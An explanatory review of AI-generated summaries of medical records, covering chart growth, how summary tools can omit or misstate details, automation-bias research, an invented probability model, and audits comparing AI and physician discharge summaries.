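# AI summaries in expert work: do they lighten the load or hide important details?

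## What is handed over when AI summarises

An AI summary is a short text that a language model writes from a longer source, such as a patient's medical record, a legal file or a stack of research papers. Language models are the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Since 2023, software companies have been building them into the programs that doctors, lawyers, researchers and officials read in, so that they can read one page instead of the whole file. Most research on the effects of these summaries comes from medicine, where a missed detail can hurt someone and the software logs how long people spend on each screen.

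Suppose an emergency physician is about to meet a woman of seventy who is short of breath and too unwell to give much of a history. Her record holds 359 notes and almost 59,000 words, the medians that *Call me Dr Ishmael* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024) found for emergency visits in 2022 at a large health system in Wisconsin. The record would fill about two hundred printed pages and take four hours to read at 240 words a minute. Emergency physicians often take on three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about 20 minutes per patient for everything, including the examination, tests and treatment, so the physician has only a few minutes to read the record.

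Doctors call the quick look that fits into this time a "chart biopsy". Our physician might open the latest discharge letter, search for the last heart scan, skim a cardiologist's note and stop there. With an AI summary, the physician instead sees a single page about the patient, and the AI has done four jobs that the physician would otherwise do. It finds the handful of notes about the patient's heart and lungs among all 359. It selects the facts that bear on today's breathlessness, which include a narrowed heart valve but probably not bunions. It condenses six paragraphs about the valve into one line. It also orders the facts, and whether that line is at the top of the page or near the bottom matters to a reader in a hurry.

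Older software took over only part of this work. A search box helps with finding, but a physician who types "echo" still looks through the hits and chooses among them. An AI summary does all four jobs before the physician has seen any of the notes.

### The size of the reading problem

In 2006, the first year of the Wisconsin record system, the median patient arrived in the emergency department with 5 notes and 1,735 words. In 2022, patients who were later admitted to a general ward had a median of 95,411 words. Patterson and colleagues found that about one visit in five came with more text than *Moby-Dick*, and that the median was nearer to *Fahrenheit 451*. Joel Gordon, the chief medical information officer of the same health system, therefore overstated the problem when he told a conference that "every chart is now the same size as 'Moby Dick,'" as Gross (2026) reported in *Doctors are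 embracing AI, with reservations*. However, Patterson and colleagues' count left out laboratory and radiology reports and anything from other hospitals.

Individual notes have grown as well. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) measured 2.7 million notes at an academic medical centre in Oregon. The median length rose 60%, from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Much of the growth is repetition. In the median 2018 note, 59% of the text matched the same author's previous note on that patient word for word. Clinicians had typed only 29% of the text, and the rest came from templates and copying.

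So a summary can leave out a great deal of repeated text without losing information, but it also has to leave out most of the text that isn't repeated. If 59% of the Wisconsin patient's record were duplicate text, some 24,000 words would remain, and a one-page, 500-word summary would keep only about 2% of them.

HealthLeaders reported an analysis of nearly 100 million outpatient encounters in 2018, in which physicians spent 16 minutes 14 seconds per encounter in the record, a third of it (a little over five minutes) on chart review. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), doctors squeeze this reading in between visits, right before the patient comes in, or even the night or weekend before.

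Outpatient clinicians spend "approaching 80 minutes" a day reviewing charts, according to *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025). The figure comes from *Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Beasley and colleagues, 2017), which analysed the computer logs of 142 family physicians from 2013 to 2016. In that study, time spent reviewing notes, medications, laboratory results and imaging added up to 76 minutes a day during clinic hours, or 98 minutes with evenings and weekends included. A later study in the same health system, *More Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024), found that chart review took 62.6 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments in 2022–23, up 13% from 2019–20.

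The two studies measured time differently, so the lower number does not mean that doctors were reading less than they had a decade earlier. The older study allowed for pauses of up to 90 seconds, while the newer measure stops counting after five seconds without a click or keystroke, so it can miss time spent reading. Review time also varies widely between clinicians. At NYU Langone Health in New York, before the summaries arrived, Silberlust and colleagues found six clinicians who averaged almost six minutes of review per visit and eleven who averaged just under two. A summary could replace far more reading for the first group.

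### The tools and their spread

Four kinds of product come up in this field, and they replace different work.

A chart summary condenses a patient's existing record for clinicians to read before or during care. At NYU, it appeared when the clinician opened the chart before a visit. The software came from Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, and used OpenAI's GPT-4. The emergency physician's case involves this tool, and someone reading a chart summary may know nothing else about the patient.

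A hospital course summary describes what happened during one hospital stay and forms part of the discharge document. An AI draft of this summary replaces writing as well as reading, and the doctor who checks it has usually treated the patient and can compare it with memory. This may be one reason why doctors receive it differently from the chart summary. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026), a physician's notes from Epic's August 2026 user meeting, reports that at one health system outpatient use of the chart summary dropped quickly, while the hospital teams were very happy with their drafted hospital course.

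In record search, a clinician asks a question, such as when the patient last had a heart scan, and the program looks up passages in the record and writes a reply. Some products link the reply to the notes behind it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes such an assistant at a European university hospital, where 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. In the pilot, summarising, looking things up and drafting notes made up over 70% of use. Clinicians keep more control over what is selected because they choose the questions, but the search won't bring up a fact that nobody thinks to ask about.

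An ambient scribe drafts the clinical note from a consultation that the doctor has just taken part in, so studies of scribes do not directly test chart summaries. They are still relevant because they show how carefully doctors check AI text, and because there are more of them. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, review both tools and judge the evidence on outcomes to be less developed for summaries than for scribes. The products are also converging. Abridge, known for its scribe, is extending an assistant that draws on the patient's chart to more than 300 health systems, by the company's own count in Pennic (2026), *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*.

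Surveys are a better guide to the use of AI summaries than availability is. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, found that 28% of physicians said they used AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. Physicians also used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%, overlapping with the first group) and for summaries of medical research (39%). Overall, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice.

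*KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) gives results from 12 organisations that run Epic's software. In these organisations, 30% of nurses used AI summaries of a shift or a patient's stay, and 54% of physicians drafted visit notes with an ambient tool. Fewer than a quarter of the clinicians who used AI felt they had received adequate training in handling its output.

Both figures are probably out of date. In August 2026, Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first to go live with a new Epic tool that pulls insights from patient records for outpatient visits (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). In September, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare gained an integration with Epic. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) collects five health system leaders' reactions to it.

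### Where a detail can drop out

A language model has no built-in information about the patient, so software has to supply it for each summary. The software retrieves some notes from the record and adds them to a prompt, a written instruction that asks for a certain kind of summary. The model then writes the summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt, the notes and the text so far.

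*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of one such tool, Epic's chart summary, as the University of California San Diego tested it in 2024. Ten physicians tried it on recent records and wrote comments. Their comments and the tool's design show several points at which a detail can go missing.

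The first task handed over is retrieval. The San Diego tool drew on hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes. If a nurse recorded a drug reaction after a phone call and no doctor repeated it in those notes, the model would not receive it. Users could also choose the notes themselves, in which case their choice may have caused the gap.

Notes that the software does retrieve may not all fit. This tool had a limit of 8,192 tokens for the notes and the finished summary combined. The median record in the Wisconsin emergency departments was 98,308 tokens, twelve times as much. One San Diego physician complained that the limit had left only two notes in the summary. In all, 27 comments concerned technical limits of this sort.

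This problem is smaller now, because the tool ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Kahl and colleagues mention that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, accepts 400,000 tokens, enough for the notes of more than three-quarters of the Wisconsin patients. They add that longer inputs take more time and money and can introduce confusion.

The AI also selects which facts to include. One physician wrote that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, but the summary left this out, even though it was in a note the model had received. Kahl and colleagues partly blame the prompt. Epic used one fixed prompt everywhere, although an emergency physician and a family doctor look for different things in the same record.

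A summary can also keep a topic but lose an important detail about it. In an invented example, a note reads "stopped lisinopril after swelling of the face", and the summary reads "blood pressure medication adjusted". The summary contains nothing false, but the next doctor who considers lisinopril won't see the warning if they read only the summary.

The standard terms classify errors by how they relate to the source. An omission is relevant information in the source that the summary leaves out, such as the transplant assessment. An inaccuracy misreports the source. In San Diego, a cardiology note described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe, but the summary described it as moderate. For the breathless woman in the emergency department, such an error could change her treatment. A hallucination has no support in the source, for example if her summary listed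 a knee operation that no note mentions.

Researchers do not apply these distinctions consistently. Kahl and colleagues classed the stenosis error as a hallucination. Silberlust and colleagues did the same with two errors at NYU, a wrong date for an endoscopy and a statement that a patient was not taking a blood thinner when the patient was. All three are inaccuracies in the stricter sense, so hallucination counts in different papers may not measure the same thing. A summary free of all these errors can still mislead, because it repeats any mistakes in the record. Rule and colleagues cite earlier research in which copied text carried outdated information from note to note.

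### Load and loss

People use these tools in the hope of saving effort. Psychologists call this kind of effort-saving cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined it as using physical action to reduce the mental work of a task, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Reading a summary also fits the definition, but a phone reminder returns what its owner entered, while a summary of a patient's chart gives the doctor a selection from notes the doctor may never have opened.

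The first question about AI summaries is whether the offloading lowers the reader's cognitive load, the mental effort that the task demands at the time. Logged minutes are not enough to tell, because a doctor might read for the same five minutes with less strain, or finish sooner and feel more harried. Checking the summary against the notes also takes effort, and this verification burden can cancel out what the summary saved.

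Researchers therefore often ask people directly, using the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. Hospitals used it before they had AI. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a scoping review, cites a trial in which electronic records scored better than paper on all six scales during ward rounds. The scores record how hard the work felt, so a doctor who skips the notes and misses the transplant assessment can truthfully report that the task was easy.

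The second question is therefore whether readers of summaries miss details they would have found on their own. Summaries have to be compared with how people actually read, and people read poorly under time pressure. Patterson and colleagues write that emergency clinicians cannot read even a small fraction of the notes available to them. At NYU, experts reviewed the errors that clinicians had reported in summaries and found that several were correct statements about things the clinicians had overlooked.

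Researchers measure this with recall, the share of all relevant items that a reader, a search or a summary captures. A summary with 80% recall captures less than a perfect reader would, but perhaps much more than a physician who had time for only three notes. That physician, however, knows that 356 notes remain unread, while a reader of the summary may assume it is complete and not open the notes, a case of automation bias. Five of the 22 clinicians at NYU said that they sometimes skipped the full notes because of the summary.

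## Theory: how a summary can free attention and hide a detail

Most of the theory behind these questions comes from research on cockpits and control rooms, where engineers automated work decades before hospitals did. It gives reasons to expect both that a summary will help its reader and that the reader will miss things.

### The case for benefit

In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez notes that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for about four chunks of information. A chunk is anything the mind treats as one item. The physician with the breathless patient may already be holding a heart valve, a kidney result, a blood thinner and a recent change of dose in mind while looking for a fifth fact in another note. With all five on one page, the physician no longer has to remember them.

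Searching also takes time. An intensive-care patient generates more than 1,400 items of data a day, not counting notes and medication orders (Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues, 2014, *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*). *Use of simulation to assess electronic health record safety* (March, Steiger and colleagues, 2013) describes an exercise in Oregon in which doctors had ten minutes with the record of a simulated patient. They opened 16 screens on average, at about 36 seconds a screen, and those who opened more screens found more of the patient's problems. Better doctors may simply click faster, but the correlation is consistent with searching limiting what people find.

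March and colleagues also cite an intensive-care display that showed doctors a selection of the data. Ahmed and colleagues designed it without a language model, and it reduced doctors' errors and their scores on the task load index. This is good evidence that selection can help. However, its designers chose in advance which data mattered, whereas a language model makes a new selection for every patient.

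The hope is that doctors will spend the attention they save on judgment. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut mammogram-reading work by 44%, and cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The evidence for open-ended diagnosis is weaker. In the only randomised trial that Sánchez found, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Neither trial tested summaries. Reading a mammogram with AI support also differs greatly from working from a summary, because the mammogram reader still has the image to look at, while the physician has a summary and 359 unopened notes.

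### Ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on the people who run automated factories, power plants and aircraft, makes the classic case for the other side. Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate and to monitor the computer. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". If the computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the human has no good way to tell which decisions to accept. Similarly, the physician has to judge whether the summary is a fair selection from the 359 notes without having time to read them.

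Bainbridge also described what operators lose when they only watch. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They gradually built up a picture of the process, made up of their own predictions and decisions. An operator who suddenly had to take over without that picture could act only on minimal information. A doctor who searches through a chart probably builds up a similar picture, including how ill the patient was last winter or which diagnosis the specialists never agreed on. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. Skimming routine notes is an easy part of chart review, but it may give the doctor the context to judge a strange result.

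Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who supervise an automated system are slow to take over when it fails. Endsley and a colleague studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. When the system failed, people who had a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. The researchers thought their grasp was poorer most likely because they had shifted from actively working things out to passively taking them in. One proposed remedy is to automate only part of the task, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored such intermediate levels. Record search is an intermediate level because the clinician chooses the questions.

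Trust makes the problem worse. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. This automation complacency implies that people may check a summary tool that rarely makes errors less than they check a poor one. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental work, and that clinicians may have to check its output less carefully to get that benefit. Bainbridge also cites an early example of verification burden. In a 1980 study by Ephrath, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer too.

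Parts of this theory fit summaries badly. Bainbridge was writing about processes that run continuously and can fail within seconds, and about operators who watch dials for half an hour while nothing happens. A summary takes a minute or two to read, and the reader can still check the notes afterward. There is also little direct evidence from clinical AI. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies and found none that had measured automation bias, complacency or verification burden with a validated instrument. They treat these ideas as hypotheses. Researchers have, however, tested some of them directly with older kinds of computer aid.

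### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied two kinds of mistake that people make with an automated aid. An error of commission is following the aid's wrong advice. An error of omission is missing something because the aid did not flag it. Both are mistakes by the person, so a detail left out of a summary causes an error of omission only if the reader doesn't find it some other way.

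In the experiment, 80 students worked through eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into its red zone. Half had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the computer could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

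Students with the computer missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported that the group with the computer also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, shows that the students with the computer did better over all 100 events, averaging 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7 for those without it. The students without the computer did better only on the events where it failed, although the abstract of the 1999 article says that they outperformed the others. The computer also did not seem to save much effort. The two groups followed the target about equally well, found the session equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard.

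The students underestimated how often the computer announced events, putting it at about 81% when it was actually 94%. However, those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, though they said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

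*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) is the closest medical parallel. In the study, 120 medical students prescribed for nine invented patients, each with one drug on the list that was clearly dangerous for that patient. With no computer alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug 49.1% of the time. With correct alerts, they missed it 8.3% of the time. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, they missed it 77.8% of the time, although their instructions were to double-check every alert against a built-in drug reference. The false alert may have drawn attention away from the dangerous drug, so the missing alert may not explain the whole increase.

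Errors of omission were not clearly more common than errors of commission in these experiments. Skitka's students made more errors of commission. In the prescribing study, students dropped a safe drug 64% of the time when given false alerts, against 7% without alerts, a bigger increase than the rise in missed errors. The argument that omissions are the more worrying fault in a summary therefore has to rest on how hard they are to check.

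### Why an omission is hard to check

If the summary for the breathless woman understates her valve disease, as the one in San Diego did, the physician can correct the mistake by reading one sentence in the cardiologist's note. If the summary leaves out a dangerous drug reaction, nothing in it points to the note that records the reaction. To rule out such omissions, the physician would have to go through all 359 notes, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Checking a statement takes one look-up however long the record is, but checking for omissions takes longer as the record grows. Links from each statement to its source make the look-ups faster but don't help the physician find what was left out.

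Bainbridge recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Omissions from a summary are hard to notice, because a summary with a gap can be as fluent and well organised as one without.

People are also bad at noticing gaps. *Fault trees*, a study of diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, found that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Someone looking at a diagram for a car that won't start, with branches for the battery, the fuel and the ignition, may not notice that a branch is missing. A summary with headings for heart, lungs and medication could have the same effect on a doctor.

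Skitka's next experiment suggests that errors of omission are harder to reduce through training. She had 144 students use the same simulator, alone or in pairs, and varied their instructions. Those who learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 for those with the ordinary training. But the lesson did not reduce errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six regardless of the training. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" on every prompt reduced either kind of error.

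Omissions are not always harder to catch than false statements. Experienced readers know what a summary should contain, so a diabetic patient's summary with no blood sugar result looks wrong to any doctor. The patient may also mention the missing fact. And readers who can check a false statement may not do so, or may check it badly. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information that contradicted it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

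Errors of omission can also have causes other than lazy reading. Alberdi (2009) argues that the word "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of why people miss what an alerting system does not flag, and that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, don't address all of the causes. A physician with 20 minutes per patient may be using the time sensibly by trusting a good summary, but will still miss what it leaves out.

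### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how the benefit and the loss can occur together. Take one detail in a patient's record that matters for today's decision, and define four probabilities:

- *u* is the chance that an unaided reader finds the detail.
- *c* is the chance that the summary contains it.
- *r* is the chance that the reader notices it in the summary, if it is there.
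- *k* is the chance that the reader recovers it from the record, if it is not in the summary.

A reader with a summary can find the detail in either of two ways. The summary contains it and the reader notices it, which has probability *cr*, or the summary lacks it and the reader recovers it from the record, which has probability (1 − *c*)*k*. So the chance of finding it with the summary is

*cr* + (1 − *c*)*k*.

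The following numbers are invented. Let *u* = 0.70, *r* = 0.95 and *k* = 0.05, so that readers usually notice what is on the page and rarely go looking for what isn't. Suppose the summary contains routine details 90% of the time and unusual ones 50% of the time. For a routine detail, the chance of finding it rises from 0.70 to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. For an unusual one it falls from 0.70 to 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.50. If the records contain 80 routine details and 20 unusual ones, the expected results are:

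| Details | Number | Found without the summary | Found with the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 56 | 68.8 |
| Unusual | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 78.8 |

A hospital that counted only the total would correctly report an improvement of almost nine details. But its doctors would also miss four unusual details that they used to find, and one of those might be the drug reaction.

To find the break-even point, set the two chances equal, *cr* + (1 − *c*)*k* = *u*, and solve for *c*:

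*c* = (*u* − *k*) / (*r* − *k*) = 0.65 / 0.90 ≈ 0.72.

Readers do better with the summary on kinds of detail that it includes more than about 72% of the time, and worse on the rest. The average does not show which kinds fall below 72%, so average quality can improve while readers miss more unusual details. Suppose a new version of the software produces summaries that include 99% of routine details but only 40% of unusual ones. The total number of details found rises again, from 78.8 to about 83.5, but the number of unusual details found drops from 10 to about 8.

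The result depends heavily on *k* and *u*. To find as many unusual details as before, the reader would have to recover 45% of those missing from the summary, which would probably require opening a large part of the record and giving up much of the time saved. The loss also disappears if unaided readers find only half of the unusual details. The loss therefore depends largely on whether the AI leaves out the same details that a hurried doctor would have missed. The model also does not account for false statements, and it treats all details as equally important, although they aren't.

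The prescribing study allows a rough comparison with real people. The students caught 51% of the dangerous drugs when they had no alert software, 92% when the software correctly flagged the drug and 22% when it failed to. With these figures as *u*, *r* and *k*, the break-even value of *c* is about 0.41, so software that flagged only half of the dangerous drugs would still have reduced the number missed. A summary probably needs to do better than that, because an alert interrupts the reader with a single warning, while a reader has to pick out the important line in a summary from all the others.

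Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a stricter test than comparison with the unaided reader. They call the result amplification only if a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone, and the person's own ability does not decline over time. The invented reader fails this test. The summary contains 82 of the 100 details, but the reader ends up with 78.8, because the reader misses some of those 82 and recovers very few of the other 18. In Di Santi and Florida's computer simulation, the pair outperformed the better partner only after the researchers added a term that let the person's own ability contribute to the result. The simulation involved no real people and its outcome follows from its assumptions, but the same limit applies to summaries, because a reader who never looks beyond the summary cannot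 find more than it contains.

### How much unaided readers miss

The invented 70% may be too high for an unaided reader. In the Oregon exercise, March and colleagues created five days of records for a 74-year-old man or woman with diabetes and septic shock, with hourly vital signs, laboratory results, medication and notes. They hid 14 problems in the record, chosen because they were common in intensive care. The 38 participants, all doctors in training, read a one-page description of the patient and then had ten minutes with the record, about as long as residents at that hospital normally spent on a patient's record before ward rounds. The participants did not know that problems had been planted in it.

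On average, participants found 41% of the problems, with individual scores ranging from 6% to 73%. Most (68%) noticed that the patient's blood sugar was poorly controlled, but only 32% noticed a wrong antibiotic dose and 16% that the patient was too heavily sedated. Only 29% recognised the change in vital signs that pointed to a new bout of sepsis, the main diagnosis in the case. Only one of the first 14 participants noticed that the researchers had mistakenly entered a blood count in which a fifth of the white cells were basophils, a type that normally makes up about 1%.

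Stephenson and colleagues extended the exercise to 116 trainees, including the earlier group, and added a second simulated patient. First-time participants found about 39% of the problems with either patient. After each session, the researchers showed the trainees what they had missed and where to find it. When 25 of them came back at least a week later for the other patient, they found about 63%. Some of this gain may come from knowing what sort of problem to look for. Still, a short lesson raised the unaided rate considerably, and summaries can be compared with this cheaper alternative.

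If *u* is 0.40 instead of 0.70, the break-even value of *c* drops to about 0.39. The invented summary would then help with unusual details too, since 0.50 is more than 0.40. This is a strong argument for summaries.

But the exercises do not show that a summary would have caught these problems. Many were trends in hourly measurements or mismatches between a dose and a laboratory result. A tool like the one in San Diego, which drew only on doctors' notes, would not have received the hourly blood pressures, so *c* might be close to zero for those problems. The researchers also scored only what trainees mentioned when they presented the patient, and some trainees may have noticed more than they said.

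In intensive care, several people read the same record. Bordley, Sakata and colleagues (2018), in *Use of a novel, electronic health record-centered, interprofessional ICU rounding simulation*, had 28 teams review simulated patients and then hold a ward round. On their own, the interns found 30.4% of the planted problems, the pharmacists 19.6% and the nurses 15.6%, while the teams found 68.6%. The three individual rates add up to almost as much, which suggests that the professions mostly found different problems. If all three read the same AI summary instead of the parts of the record they know best, they may all miss the same details, and the ward round would no longer catch them.

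## Audits: what AI summaries leave out

One of the four probabilities in the invented calculation is *c*, the chance that a summary contains a given detail. Researchers can estimate it without watching anyone use the summary. They give experts a summary and the record behind it, and the experts mark what is missing, wrong or made up. Doctors leave things out too, so in the better audits the experts also mark a doctor's summary of the same patient, without knowing which summary is which.

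Most of these comparisons use hospital course summaries, because doctors already write one when they discharge a patient. Doctors rarely summarize a whole chart, so researchers who audit AI chart summaries usually have no human-written summary to compare them with.

### AI and human summaries compared

The most detailed comparison, from the University of California, San Francisco, is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), which covered 100 hospital stays of three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from the notes of the stay, and 22 physicians compared it with the one the patient's own doctor had written. They liked the two about equally, with average quality scores of 3.67 out of 5 for the AI and 3.77 for the doctors. They found the AI text more concise and coherent but less comprehensive.

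Two hospital doctors also checked each pair for errors against all the notes. The AI narratives averaged 2.91 errors and the doctors' narratives 1.82. Omissions explain most of the gap, with 1.75 per AI narrative and 0.86 per doctor's narrative. The AI also made more inaccurate statements (0.93 compared with 0.65), but no more hallucinations (0.23 compared with 0.31, a difference that could be chance). Some of the doctors' "hallucinations" may have been true, since a doctor can put something in the discharge summary that nobody had written down before.

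The reviewers scored each error from 0 to 7 for the harm it could do. A score of 1 means mild distress or inconvenience, and 4 or more means potential for permanent harm. The average was about 1.35 for both the AI and the doctors. Eleven errors scored 4 or more, of which the AI made six and the doctors five. Ten of the eleven were omissions.

These were fairly easy cases, because the researchers excluded patients who had moved between specialties, as well as stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes. The median emergency patient's whole record in Wisconsin is more than three times that long.

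In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested Epic's drafting tool on 100 stays of four to eight days at NYU. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the time, and at least one of the researchers worked for Epic. Ten doctors in training read each patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each hospital course summary without knowing whether the AI or the patient's doctors had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the text by the patients' doctors.

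Less editing does not necessarily mean a better draft. Someone with three minutes can fix a clumsy sentence, but to add a missing fact they have to remember it or go back to the record. Small and colleagues therefore had eight senior hospital doctors make 200 blind comparisons of the edited versions. The senior doctors found the AI-drafted versions more complete, but they judged the doctors' version freer of confabulations in 52 comparisons and the AI's in 19. Most of these differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many to awkward wording or events in the wrong order, but the errors were in text that a doctor had already edited.

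Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the same Epic tool, using GPT-4o, at the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of Dutch summaries, each with one written by a doctor and one by the AI. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both types. The doctors' summaries scored higher for completeness and the AI's for conciseness. Twenty AI summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of these had gaps in the account of the patient's illness and treatment, nine in the management plan and five in the medication. For 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's, both of the clinicians who rated the summary said they would trust it for routine use.

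The Groningen raters reported no hallucinations, but without the patients' records they had little chance of recognising a plausible one. They could notice an omission only if it left an obvious gap or the other version contained the missing fact. A drug reaction that both versions left out would not have lowered either score.

The study that most closely tests summaries for reading before a consultation comes from British general practice. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had seven general practitioners invent 70 patient records, each with ten consultations over at least two years. GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both summaries. The doctors' summaries scored 7.39 out of 10 on average and the AI's 7.00, but the raters thought the AI was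 less likely to leave out important information. Their main complaint about the AI's summaries was padding. They agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 40.5% of ratings for the AI's summaries, compared with 91.9% for the doctors'. Both had few errors, with 11 reports of wrong information in the AI's summaries and 12 in the doctors'.

The blinding largely failed, because the raters guessed correctly who had written a summary about 90% of the time. They were also co-authors of the paper, and the human summaries came from their small group, which could have biased the scores in the doctors' favour. On the other hand, ten tidy consultations are much easier to summarise than 359 notes full of copied text. Even so, the doctors took a median of seven minutes to read a record before summarising it, while GPT-4 took 16 seconds to do both. A British appointment normally lasts ten minutes.

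Emergency physicians often start a note with a "one-liner", a single sentence with the patient's age, relevant history and complaint. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's one-liners with physicians' own for 99 emergency visits at UCSF. The AI's scored higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). The 21 reviewers preferred the AI's sentence in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%, and had no preference in the rest. With only 99 cases, the difference in preference could be due to chance, but the differences in scores are too large for that.

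However, the method of comparison favoured the AI. Reviewers checked both sentences against the notes given to the AI, which included at most one of each type from the patient's last hospital stay. The physician who wrote the original sentence had met the patient and could read the rest of the record. If the patient mentioned a new diagnosis at the bedside and the physician wrote it down, a reviewer could have marked it as unsupported. The notes averaged about 5,600 words, a tenth of the median Wisconsin record, and reviewers could not count omissions from older notes.

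GPT-4o also selected which of these notes to use, based on their titles and the patient's complaint. In the eight visits for shortness of breath, it selected the electrocardiogram every time and the heart scan seven times. It did not select a specialist's consultation note in any of the eight, though some of these patients may not have had one. The cardiologist's opinion on the breathless woman with the narrowed valve would be in such a note.

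### Longer summaries omit less

These five comparisons disagree about whether AI summaries are less complete than doctors' summaries. Length explains much of the disagreement.

| Study | AI text compared with the doctors' text | Completeness of the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | More concise, according to reviewers | Lower, with twice as many omissions |
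| Mehri and colleagues | Shorter (124 words against 204) | Lower |
| Small and colleagues | Longer (237 words against 207 after editing) | Higher |
| Shemtob and colleagues | Same target of 100 words, but more superfluous content | Fewer important omissions |
| Golchini and colleagues | One sentence each, with the AI's often more inclusive | Higher |

The results from NYU and Groningen are the most informative because both hospitals tested Epic's hospital course tool and got opposite results. The NYU team spent six weeks writing its own prompt, with examples of good summaries and a chosen length. The Groningen team had to use Epic's standard prompt, which was the same for every department. The models and the doctors also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. But it seems an AI summary can be more or less complete than a doctor's depending on the tool's setup, which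 a hospital can change.

All five comparisons used models that OpenAI released in 2023 or 2024, so their scores are out of date. Some of the faults came from limits that newer models no longer have. At NYU, the patient's notes were too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so the tool summarised each note, then each day, and then the differences between days. Small and colleagues report that these summaries of summaries often got the order of events wrong. Epic's tool also now links its statements to the notes they are based on.

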